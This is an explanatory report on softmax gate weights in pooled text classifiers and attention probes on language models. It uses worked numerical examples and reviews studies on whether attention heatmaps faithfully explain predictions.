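# Per-token gate weights as explanations of text classifiers: what softmax weights over sequence positions can and cannot show

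## How a text classifier turns token scores into gate weights

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or harmful or harmless for a message to a chatbot. Neural classifiers split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and compute a vector of numbers for each one. Texts vary in length, but the classifier must compute the label from a fixed number of values, so at some point it has to combine the token vectors into one. It can average them, or it can take a weighted average with weights computed from the text itself. To compute the weights, a small learned function gives each token a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

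Developers can easily display such weights by colouring each word according to its weight, and the resulting heatmap appears to explain the label. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) presents its weights as "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) traces the dispute over this interpretation to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who shuffled the weights of trained classifiers and found that the predictions seldom changed. The same kind of weights now appears in attention probes, small classifiers that researchers train on the internal activations of large language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its work on probes informed the misuse monitors deployed in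 Gemini, Google's language model.

### Scores, weights and values

A pooled classifier decides from a weighted sum over token positions. It contains one or more gates, each a learned scoring function that gives every position a number. Most papers call a gate an attention head, while others call it a query, and Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) call it a hop in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to prefer the word "gate". They argued that when a classifier has only one input text, its attention step amounts to a gating unit, a component that scales signals up or down.

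For a text of T tokens and a classifier with G gates, the gate score $s_{g,t}$ is the raw number that gate g gives to position t. Bibal and colleagues describe two common ways to compute it. The additive method passes the token's vector through a small network, while the dot-product method multiplies the vector by a learned query vector. The two generally perform alike. In translation, the query changes with each word the system produces. A classifier with a single text has nothing to supply a changing query, so its query is either a trained constant or absent, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Each gate therefore applies one fixed rule to every token of every text.

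The softmax turns scores into gate weights:

$$a_{g,t} = \frac{\exp(s_{g,t})}{\sum_{u=1}^{T}\exp(s_{g,u})}$$

Each gate's weights sum to 1 over the text, so a position can gain weight only if other positions lose it. If a gate gave all T positions the same score, each would get a weight of 1/T, the uniform baseline. The weights depend only on differences between scores. A score one unit above another yields a weight about 2.72 times as large, while adding ten to every score changes nothing.

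The weight then multiplies something. In most papers' equations that is the token's whole vector $h_t$, and a linear classifier with coefficients $w_g$ reads the pooled vector afterwards. Since pooling and reading are both linear, their order is immaterial:

$$w_g \cdot \sum_t a_{g,t}\,h_t = \sum_t a_{g,t}\,(w_g \cdot h_t)$$

The classifier behaves exactly as if each position held one number, $v_{g,t} = w_g \cdot h_t$, which the gate weight scales. That number is the value, and weight times value is the position's contribution through that gate. With a bias b, a constant that does not depend on the text, the whole output is

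$$y = b + \sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{g,t}\,v_{g,t}$$

In a two-class problem, the sign of y determines the label. The rearrangement fails if a non-linear step follows the pooling. Lin and colleagues, for instance, put a two-layer network after their pooled vectors, so the output can't be written as a sum of fixed numbers, one per position.

When a classifier has several classes, each position has one value per class but still only one weight per gate. In the code that EleutherAI, an open research group, published in August 2025, only the array of values has an extra dimension for the classes. A heatmap of gate weights for a news classifier is therefore the same whether one asks why the label was "sport" or why it was not "politics".

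### A worked example: "not a good film"

Suppose a film-review classifier with two gates and a bias of zero receives the four tokens "not a good film". The numbers below are invented, but a real pooled classifier uses the same arithmetic.

| Token | Score, gate A | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score, gate B | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 2 | 0.610 | −3 | −1.83 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
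| a | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | 0.225 | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.610 | 1 | 0.61 |
| film | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Sum | | 1 | | −1.38 | | 1 | | 0.72 |

For gate A, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 12.11, gives the weights. Multiplying each weight by its value and adding the products gives −1.38. Gate B has the same four exponentials in a different order and yields 0.72. The output is about −0.66, so the classifier labels the text negative. If it converts outputs to probabilities with the logistic function, the probability of "positive" is 0.34.

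The classifier labels the text negative, but gate B puts most of its weight on "good", so a heatmap of gate B alone would highlight the one word of praise. Averaging the two gates would also put the most weight on "good". In gate A, "a" and "film" each have a weight of 0.083 but contribute nothing, because their values are zero. Because the weights have no sign, gate A's heatmap shows "not" and "good" only as darker and lighter shades, although their values (−3 and 2) have opposite effects on the classification.

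### From recurrent classifiers to attention probes

Early pooled classifiers were built on recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and carry a running state. Until then, classifiers had usually used the final state, or an average or maximum over all states. Lin and colleagues suspected that carrying a whole sentence's meaning through to the last step was hard, and unnecessary if the classifier could use every state directly.

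Yang and colleagues built a two-level version, in which a word-level gate pools the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and a sentence-level gate pools the sentences into a document vector. They describe the learned query as a fixed question, roughly "what is the informative word", put to each position. Setting that query to zero makes every weight uniform, which gave them a control with the same architecture but plain averages. Compared with this control, the learned weights raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.2% on Yelp 2013 reviews and from 47.8% to 49.4% on IMDB film reviews. These gains are consistent but small, so the network achieved most of its accuracy with uniform weights. Their heatmaps coloured each word by its word weight multiplied by the square root of its sentence weight, rather than by the raw word weight, so that a high-weight word in a low-weight sentence would stay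 visible.

Lin and colleagues introduced several gates over one text and added a training penalty to stop the gates from duplicating each other. The penalty grows when two gates put weight on the same positions or when a single gate spreads its weight widely, so part of the sharpness of a peaked heatmap from such a model comes from the penalty. They drew one heatmap per gate and another from the weights summed over gates. They described each weight as the amount that the token's state contributes, but this description leaves out the value in the notation above.

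An attention probe uses the same mechanism but replaces the recurrent network with a frozen language model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines probes as small classifiers that read out information a larger model represents internally, without changing that model. A simple probe reads the activation at the last token or the average activation over tokens. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single-gate attention probe with only two learned vectors, q to produce the scores and v to produce the values.

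They needed the attention probe for a fair test of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. They wanted to know whether probes on those features beat ordinary probes. On 60 datasets, feature probes that pooled over all tokens won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also include an attention probe, the figure fell to 8.7%. Both EleutherAI and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, credit this work with the first attention probe. That is true at most for language models, since *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) lists V-JEPA, a 2024 vision model, among earlier systems that used attention pooling to probe frozen representations.

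McKenzie and colleagues trained the single-gate attention probe on activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, to detect conversations in which a lot is at stake for someone. They compared it with five other ways of combining tokens, including a "softmax probe" that uses one learned vector for both score and value. In the softmax probe, a token's weight rises with its value, so the weights rank the tokens by how strongly each one points towards "high stakes". The attention probe learns separate vectors for score and value, so a token can have a large weight whether its value is strongly positive, strongly negative or zero. The two probes differed little in accuracy. The attention probe did best on the development data, while the softmax probe did slightly better on the test data, so these results don't require a developer to give up the softmax probe's more readable weights.

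EleutherAI extended the design to several gates and added a learned position bias, a term proportional to the token's index that lets a gate give more weight to tokens near one end of the text. On one collection of datasets, using a single gate gave mixed results compared with plain averaging, but using eight mostly beat it. The weights also became flatter as the number of gates rose, by EleutherAI's entropy measure. Kramár and colleagues use several gates without the position bias, and first pass each token's activation through a small shared network.

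They also show how to run such a probe while a language model is still generating text. Earlier activations do not change when a new token arrives, so the probe only needs to store each gate's running output A and the running sum Z of exponentiated scores. For a new token with score s and value v, the probe adds exp(s) to Z, computes the weight β = exp(s)/Z from the updated Z, and changes the output to A + β(v − A). In the example, gate A's output after each of the four tokens is −3, −2.64, −1.51 and −1.38, and the last value matches the table.

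Designs from 2026 differ mostly in such details. *ReLope* (2026), which uses a probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly, pools text and image tokens with one query and starts that query near zero, so that training begins from almost uniform weights. EleutherAI also starts its query at zero. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains each attention probe three times from different random starts and averages the scores. Its per-token heatmaps, however, come from its mean-pooling probe, which gives every token the weight 1/T. The colours show each token's own score, which is its value in this report's notation. Such a heatmap can look like a heatmap of gate weights even though it plots a different quantity.

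### What the softmax runs over

The softmax runs over positions in all these probes and classifiers. EleutherAI's code selects that axis with a single function argument. Other choices are possible, and "the weight on this token" means something different under each. The table applies four of them to the scores and values of "not a good film".

| Softmax over | What sums to 1 | Gate A's weights (not, a, good, film) | Output |
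|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Each gate's weights | 0.610, 0.083, 0.225, 0.083 | −0.66 |
| Gates | Each token's weights | 0.881, 0.500, 0.269, 0.269 | −1.01 |
| Both jointly | All eight weights together | 0.305, 0.041, 0.112, 0.041 | −0.33 |
| Neither (sigmoid of each score) | Nothing | 0.881, 0.500, 0.731, 0.500 | +0.07 |

When the softmax runs over gates, every token's weights sum to 1, whether the token is "a" or "not", so the totals cannot rank tokens. A single gate's weights still vary along the text, but each one shows how that token's total is split between the gates. In the example, gate A gives "a" a weight of 0.500 and "good" a weight of 0.269, because gate B scores "good" higher than gate A does. With only one gate, every weight is 1. The weights across the whole text sum to T, the number of tokens, so longer texts produce larger outputs unless the classifier divides by the length.

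A joint softmax over positions and gates makes the average weight 1/(TG), here 0.125, which is the baseline for judging any single weight. It also makes the output depend on the overall level of a gate's scores. Adding 1 to all four of gate A's scores leaves the output at −0.66 under the usual softmax over positions. Under the joint softmax, the same change raises gate A's share of the total weight from 0.5 to 0.73 and moves the output from −0.33 to −0.82.

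The sigmoid maps each score to a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so a text can have many large weights or none. Applying it to these scores changes the label to positive, which shows that the normalisation is part of the computation and not just a way to display the scores. This is not an argument against sigmoid gates, because a classifier trained with them would have learned different scores.

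Kramár and colleagues describe a probe that drops the weighted sum as well as normalisation. They found it with AlphaEvolve, an automated search in which a language model writes candidate programs and receives their error rates as feedback. The search started from an attention probe and closed about half the gap between that probe and a perfect one on the weighted error measure it was minimising. Each channel of the new probe multiplies a projected activation, the counterpart of a value, by the softplus of a gate score. Softplus, ln(1 + exp(s)), is always positive and has no upper limit. For each channel, the probe keeps only the largest product in the text and the smallest with its sign reversed. A final linear layer combines the results.

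If the two gates of the example served as channels, gate A's products would be −6.38 for "not", 2.63 for "good" and 0 for the other two tokens, and the probe would keep 2.63 and 6.38. From gate B it would keep 2.13, at "good", and 0. The token "film" has a gate factor of 1.31 in gate B, nearly twice that of "a", so a heatmap of gate factors would colour it even though it has no effect on the output.

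### What a heatmap could be right or wrong about

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction unchanged.

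Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because a sensible-looking heatmap signals a correct label, but the highlighting is unrelated to how the classifier works. They conclude that human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. For the same reason, they argue that models described by their designers as interpretable by construction, including attention-based classifiers, should not be assumed to give faithful explanations. A heatmap implies that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which can be tested, for example, by erasing the tokens with the largest weights and measuring how much the prediction changes. Because they expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, they call for judging faithfulness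 by degree rather than as yes or no.

Any such test of gate weights first requires deciding what the heatmap is meant to show. It may show only how the weight is distributed over positions, for example that gate A put 0.610 of its weight on position 1 in this text. That is true by construction. It may instead be meant to show the pattern the classifier uses, or what about a text makes it output "negative", and the weights are only part of that explanation. Bastings and Filippova, who prefer other ways of scoring tokens, concede that any set of per-token scores explains a prediction only "in a very narrow sense". Current practice is consistent with this. When *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses an attention probe to push a language model towards a behaviour, it adds to the activations a direction taken from the vector that produces the values,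 and does not use the query that produces the gate weights.

In the example, at least three patterns could explain the weight of 0.610 on "not". Gate A may give high scores to negating words, or it may give a high score to whatever token comes first. If the network reads in both directions, the vector at "not" can also carry information about "good", so the gate may be responding to a negation followed by praise. All three patterns produce the same heatmap for this text. They would differ on "a film that is not good", where the negation no longer comes first, and on "not a bad film", where no praise follows the negation.

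## The view that gate weights show what the classifier uses

Gate A drew 61% of its pooled vector from the position of "not", whichever pattern produced the weight of 0.610. The case for reading a heatmap as an explanation starts from this fact. Many explanation methods run after the classifier has finished and estimate how much each token mattered, whereas the classifier itself multiplies by the gate weights to compute its output. On this view, the weights show which positions the classifier drew on in a given text. Wiegreffe and Pinter, defending attention weights in 2019, stressed that such weights need not be the only account of a decision.

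### What a small weight rules out

The view has its firmest support where a heatmap shows almost no colour. A position contributes its weight times its value, so if no value in a gate is larger than M in either direction, a position with weight a adds or subtracts at most aM. With M = 3 and a weight of 0.001, that is 0.003. Dropping the position from the sum can have a slightly larger effect, because the other weights then grow until they sum to 1 again. If the gate's output was o and the position's value was v, the new output o′ satisfies

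$$o' - o = \frac{a\,(o - v)}{1 - a}, \qquad |o' - o| \le \frac{2aM}{1 - a}$$

In "not a good film", dropping "film" from the sum moves gate A's output from −1.38 to −1.51, even though "film" has a value of zero. If a position has a weight of 0.001 and M = 3, dropping it changes the gate's output by at most about 0.006. If the sum of these limits over all gates is less than the distance between the classifier's output and zero, dropping the position cannot change the label.

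The argument holds only if the values are bounded, and in some classifiers they aren't. In the most common recurrent networks, every number in a token's state lies between −1 and 1, which limits the values. Language model activations have no such limit. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) cites earlier findings of "massive activations", a few numbers far larger than the rest. A position with a weight of 0.01 and a value of 500 would contribute 5, so applying the argument to an attention probe requires measuring the values first.

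Even with a known limit, the argument covers only a position's own term in the final sum. Many small terms can add up. If one token in a 501-token text has a weight of 0.5 and the others have 0.001 each, the others together hold half the weight. The argument also doesn't cover earlier layers. If the network has already carried the negation into the vector at "good", the word "not" can decide the label even though its own position has almost no weight.

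The argument also does not cover replacing a token instead of dropping it. Replacing "a" with another word could give that position a high score and a large share of the weight. If a non-linear network follows the pooling, a small weight still limits the change in the pooled vector, but the effect on the output depends on how sharply the network responds to that change.

### How training concentrates the weights

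A large weight proves less than a small one, since the value it multiplies may be zero. Theoretical work on training gives some reason to expect large weights and large values to go together. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, analysed a very simple pooled classifier with one gate and two classes. No network precedes the pooling, so each word s has a single trainable vector $E_s$ wherever it occurs. Its score is the dot product of $E_s$ with a learned query p, and its value is the dot product of $E_s$ with a fixed vector v of length 1. They define a word's importance from the training data:

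$$\alpha_s = \frac{n_s^{+} - n_s^{-}}{nT}$$

Here $n_s^{+}$ and $n_s^{-}$ count the word's occurrences in positive and negative texts, and $nT$ is the total number of tokens in $n$ texts of $T$ tokens each. In 1,000 reviews of 100 tokens, a word that occurs 60 times in positive reviews and 20 times in negative ones has an importance of 0.0004. A word that occurs equally often in both has an importance of zero.

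One training step from a random start provably adds approximately $\frac{\eta}{2}\alpha_s v$ to each word's vector, where η is the step size. The gate weights are nearly uniform at that point, so each occurrence of a word pushes its vector towards v in a positive text and away from v in a negative one. After this step, words that appear more often in one class have values of the matching sign, while the values of words spread evenly across the classes have barely changed.

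Wu and colleagues then froze the word vectors and trained only the query. For this stage they assumed that every text contains exactly one class-specific word, which occurs only in texts of its class, and that all its other words are irrelevant, meaning equally frequent in both classes. Shifting weight to the class-specific word lowers the loss, so the query grows without limit and the softmax gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring tokens. If the query's direction converges, those tokens must include the class-specific word. Irrelevant words may tie with it for the highest score, and Wu and colleagues show that the tied tokens then contribute equally to the output. Under a further assumption, the query selects no irrelevant words.

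A heatmap of this classifier would therefore colour the word that determines the label, possibly along with some irrelevant ones. Film reviews do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because "good" also occurs in negative reviews and several words often point to the label. The theorem also requires vectors with more than 10<sup>44</sup> dimensions, even for two texts of two tokens.

This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer model on IMDB and Yelp reviews and found a similar pattern, in which words more frequent in one class had values that favoured that class and also had higher scores. This evidence is about words across a whole dataset, so a weight in a single review could still mislead.

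Varre and colleagues obtained a related result in a model that contains no words at all. Each position has its own freely trainable score $s_t$ and value $v_t$, and training pushes the weighted sum of values upwards. With $a_t$ for the softmax weight, the two change over time as

$$\dot{s}_t = \gamma\, a_t\Big(v_t - \sum_u a_u v_u\Big), \qquad \dot{v}_t = \gamma\, c\, a_t$$

where c is a positive constant and γ shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. A score rises if the position's value is above the weighted average and falls if it is below. A value grows in proportion to its weight. Suppose three positions start with equal weights and values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first score rises and the third falls, so the first position gains weight, its value then grows faster than the others, and the gap widens.

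Varre and colleagues proved that under the logistic loss, which is standard for two-class problems, the position with the highest starting value ends up with all the weight. This happens slowly, since their upper bound on the other weights falls only with the logarithm of training time. With squared error, the weight concentrates only partially. When they replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each position, the weight did not concentrate in the same way, because a sigmoid does not compare positions with their average.

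The theorem does not apply directly to attention probes, because their scores and values cannot change freely at each position. EleutherAI measured flatter weights in probes with more gates after 500 training steps, so concentration has to be checked case by case.

### Changing one word

Varre and colleagues also tested how concentrated weights relate to a classifier's decisions. They divided a vocabulary into equal sets, one per label, and built each text from words in a single set. Any one word reveals the label, so a classifier could do equally well by weighting all words the same. They then changed one word in a text to try to flip the prediction.

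Changing one word easily reversed the predictions of a softmax transformer with one layer and one attention head. The effect gradually faded with more heads and layers. The proposed explanation is that different heads concentrate on different tokens, so one changed word no longer controls the whole output.

The one-head result fits the view that concentrated weights show what a classifier relies on. If such a classifier puts nearly all its weight on one word, a heatmap highlighting that word correctly shows what the classifier used. The heatmap would still mislead a reader who took it as a description of the text, in which every other word pointed to the same label. Flipping the prediction by replacing a word also does not prove that the replaced word had the largest weight, because the new word may receive weight that the old one never had.

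### Cues that the weights brought to light

Developers often look at heatmaps to find out whether a classifier relies on something it should not. EleutherAI gives an example from Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. In the texts that activated its single-gate probe most strongly, it found that the probe attended to gender-related words. EleutherAI's write-up does not specify which label the probe was predicting. Attention to these words would be expected if the label was gender, but would be a bias that a developer would want to know about if it was occupation.

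The observation also comes from the strongest examples, and it was not checked with a removal test. Deleting the gender words, and separately the same number of random words, would show whether the predictions depended on the gender words.

Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) did run a removal test in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. Their classifier reads the description of a court case and predicts which statutes apply. It weights sentences instead of tokens. Each statute has its own three gates, with queries computed from the statute's text, so the heatmap can differ from one predicted statute to the next.

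The model also encodes each sentence separately, so no sentence can pass information to another before the pooling. This removes one objection to treating a small weight as a sign of little influence, which is that in other models a sentence with a small weight can still affect the output through the encodings of other sentences. However, a non-linear layer follows the pooling, so the output is not a simple sum of the sentences' contributions.

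Pawar and colleagues explained each predicted statute by taking the highest-weighted sentence from each gate, which gave one to three sentences. They checked whether the model still predicted the statute without these sentences, and then whether it did so with only these sentences. The ILSI dataset contains Indian cases with 100 possible sections of the penal code, and the ECtHR_B dataset contains European Court of Human Rights cases with ten possible articles.

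| Dataset | Statutes predicted | Predictions lost without the top sentences | Predictions kept with only the top sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSI | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| ECtHR_B | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

The test cases average 57 sentences in ILSI and 72 in ECtHR_B, so the one to three sentences removed are usually a small part of the text. Losing 43.0% of the predictions after so small a cut suggests that the weights identified sentences that mattered. But Pawar and colleagues report no random-removal control like the one Serrano and Smith used in their 2019 erasure tests. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 43.0%, or of the much smaller 12.2%, would also have been lost by removing the same number of sentences at random.

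The high percentages in the last column need a control for the same reason. A few random sentences might often produce the same prediction, because there are only ten possible articles and an applicable statute counts three times as much as an inapplicable one in the training loss.

Pawar and colleagues suggest that the European cases lose so few predictions because they are longer and repeat themselves. That would fit both figures for ECtHR_B. If several sentences support the same article, the top one can be enough on its own, but when it is removed, the softmax can shift its weight to the next. Losing few predictions after removal is therefore weak evidence against the weights when a text is repetitive.

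They also found, by inspecting cases, that some descriptions name the statute the model is supposed to predict, and they masked all numbers before training. Training a model on the unmasked text would have been a better test of the weights, because the shortcut was known in advance and they could have checked whether the gates gave high weight to the sentences that contained it.

### Whether readers find the highlights useful

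Pawar and colleagues hope that lawyers will discard a predicted statute when its explanation makes no sense. Whether lawyers do so depends on how people respond to highlighted text, which is a question of plausibility. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) studied this response in five medical experts, who each classified 200 research articles by study design. The highlights showed attention weights from the final layer of XLNet, a transformer, averaged over its heads. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability were on a scale from 1 to 5.

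They rated the predicted probability above 4 on average, while the highest average rating for the highlights was around 3. The ratings also varied with how the interface displayed the weights. For systematic reviews, background shading averaged 2.58 and bars under the words averaged 1.75, even though people can judge the length of a bar more precisely than a shade of colour.

Five experts are a small sample. The study also did not test whether removing the highlighted words changed the predictions, so its low ratings measure only how plausible the highlights seemed to the experts.

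### A current design for auditing

Designers still use softmax pooling in classifiers meant for people to inspect. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) presents a design for auditing classifiers of emotion and toxic language. At each selected layer of a transformer, a small module converts every token's vector into a few dozen numbers, called concepts. A sigmoid then scales each concept by a factor between 0 and 1. The paper calls this sigmoid a gate, but the per-token weights come from a softmax over positions, which then pools the scaled concepts into one summary per layer. A second softmax combines these summaries separately for each label.

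Their main test removes concepts after the pooling. They rank each layer's concepts by the product of the layer's weight, the concept's pooled value and the classifier's coefficient. They then set the ten concepts that most support a label to zero and recompute the prediction. On GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels, the label's probability fell by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.001 when they removed ten concepts at random. For the main toxicity label, the drops were 0.347 and 0.003.

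Unlike the statute study, this test includes a random control, although ten random concepts out of 672 are an easy baseline to beat. On GoEmotions, a comparison model trained without the penalties meant to make the concepts more selective and distinct produced an even larger gap between targeted and random removal (0.368 against 0.282). Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that the gap measures how much the classifier relies on the removed concepts, not whether they are meaningful to a person.

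The ranking uses the concepts' values and coefficients as well as the weights, and the removal does not change the token weights. Testing those weights would require removing the highest-weighted tokens before pooling and comparing the result with that of removing random tokens.

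## The view that gate weights are not explanations

Sceptics accept that the classifier multiplies by its gate weights, but they deny that a larger weight means the token mattered more to the decision, which is how most people read a heatmap. Their best-known experiments date from 2019, several years before attention probes on language models, and used small classifiers, mostly recurrent ones. Some experiments compared the weights with other measures of importance, and others removed highly weighted positions to see whether the label changed.

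### Comparing the weights with other importance scores

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if weights show how much each word mattered, they should rank the words roughly as other importance measures do. They trained classifiers with one softmax gate on seven two-class tasks. Their main model was a bidirectional recurrent network, and for contrast they trained a context-free model, in which each token's vector depends only on that token.

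They compared the weights with two measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word's input. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the classifier is run again without the word. For each text, they computed Kendall's τ between the ranking of words by weight and the ranking by each measure. τ is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

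The table gives the average τ for texts in each of the two classes.

| Task | Average tokens | Gradient, recurrent | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, context-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.71 |
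| Baseball or hockey posts | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| World or business news | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

Most correlations in the recurrent model lie between 0.3 and 0.5, but those for the sports posts are close to zero. Nearly all the hospital records show a statistically significant correlation, but Jain and Wallace attribute this to the records' length, because a weak correlation is easier to detect among 2,000 tokens than among 20.

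The much higher figures for the context-free model partly follow from how they computed the gradient. They held the gate weights fixed while differentiating. For one gate, and up to a factor shared by all words, the gradient at word t is then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \sum_u a_u \frac{\partial v_u}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the word's input vector. In the context-free model a word affects only its own value, so the sum reduces to $a_t\,\partial v_t/\partial x_t$. The weight is then a factor in the very score it is being compared with. In a recurrent network, the word also changes the values at other positions, which have weights of their own, and the link weakens. Jain and Wallace treat the context-free model as an exception that matters little, since such simple models are not the ones people most need to understand.

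Kendall's τ is also a severe test for a heatmap. A review of 179 tokens contains 15,931 pairs of tokens, and about 89% of them involve none of the ten highest-weighted tokens. τ therefore depends mostly on the order of tokens that the heatmap leaves almost uncoloured. Comparing only the top tokens would better match how people use heatmaps, but there is no agreed way to decide how many to include.

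### When importance measures disagree

Jain and Wallace argued that poor agreement with several measures should worry anyone who relies on the weights, although they did not claim that gradients or leave-one-out scores are the ground truth. According to Bibal and colleagues, even Wiegreffe and Pinter, who defended attention weights, accepted this point.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, rejected agreement between methods as a test of explanations, because a disagreement between two rankings of the words is not enough to tell which one is wrong. They compared attention with five other methods on 500 test texts per dataset, for each of three training runs. One of the five, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the text with an uninformative baseline. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP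 build on those two methods to approximate SHAP, a scheme for dividing a prediction among the words.

Neely and colleagues used the raw gate weights for the recurrent classifier. DistilBERT, a small transformer, has no single gate, so for it they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. The table gives the range of average τ on two sentiment datasets.

| Classifier and dataset | Attention with the five methods | The five methods with each other |
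|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| Recurrent, SST-2 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.55 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.50 |

For DistilBERT, the objection is convincing, because it makes little sense to reject attention for failing to match methods that do not match each other. Every correlation above 0.3 is between a method and the SHAP variant built on it. The two SHAP variants approximate the same quantity, yet their correlation is only 0.11 on IMDb and 0.04 on SST-2.

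The objection is weaker for the recurrent classifier, the kind Jain and Wallace studied. For that classifier, the five methods agree fairly well with each other, and the gate weights are the outlier. Shared use of gradients cannot fully explain this agreement, since LIME uses no gradients and still correlates at 0.44 to 0.65 with the other four. All five methods could share an error, so their agreement does not prove the gate weights wrong. But general disagreement among methods cannot explain the low correlations Jain and Wallace reported in 2019.

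Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. But asking people measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Removing weights until the label changes

Erasure tests compare the weights with the classifier's own behaviour, so they need no second explanation method as a reference. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran such tests on four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions sorted into ten topics, IMDB reviews with ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five. Half of their models followed Yang and colleagues' hierarchical design, in which the final gate assigns weights to sentences. The other half were "flat", with one gate over all the words. Serrano and Smith built each design with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that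 combines each word only with its near neighbours, and with no encoder.

Serrano and Smith set a position's weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and left all the token vectors unchanged. The test therefore shows whether the weights rank the vectors entering the final gate by importance, but not how those vectors relate to the original words. Serrano and Smith describe passing this test as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

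In their first test, they removed the highest weight and, separately, a randomly chosen one. Removing the highest weight changed the output more in the vast majority of texts, and most exceptions were near-ties. But the two effects were often almost equal, even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4. In the hierarchical recurrent models, 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, changed label when the highest-weighted sentence was removed but not when a random one was. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed the label.

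The unchanged labels are ambiguous evidence because a text may repeat the information that decides its label, as in the European court cases. Serrano and Smith partly attribute the result to this repetition, but they still found it surprising because these models usually weight ten sentences or fewer.

Their second test deals with repetition by removing weights one after another until the label changes. A better order should change the label after fewer removals. They compared four orders: random, by weight, by gradient, and by gradient multiplied by weight. The gradient measures how much a small increase in a position's weight would raise the probability of the predicted label.

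Removing positions in order of weight can take more steps to change the label than removing them in order of gradient. In an invented example, a gate gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are 0, 2 and −1. The output is 0.4, so the label is positive. After each removal, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Removing the position with the largest weight first raises the output to 0.8, and removing the second position next lowers it to −1 and changes the label. In a two-class linear classifier with a positive output, the gradient with respect to a weight is proportional to the position's value, so the gradient order starts with the second position. Removing it lowers the output to −0.29 and changes the label in one step.

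Serrano and Smith found this pattern often in the 16 models that had an encoder. Removing positions in order of weight usually changed the label sooner than removing them at random. But in ten of the 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those for which the weight order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further, so the weights added a little information to the gradients.

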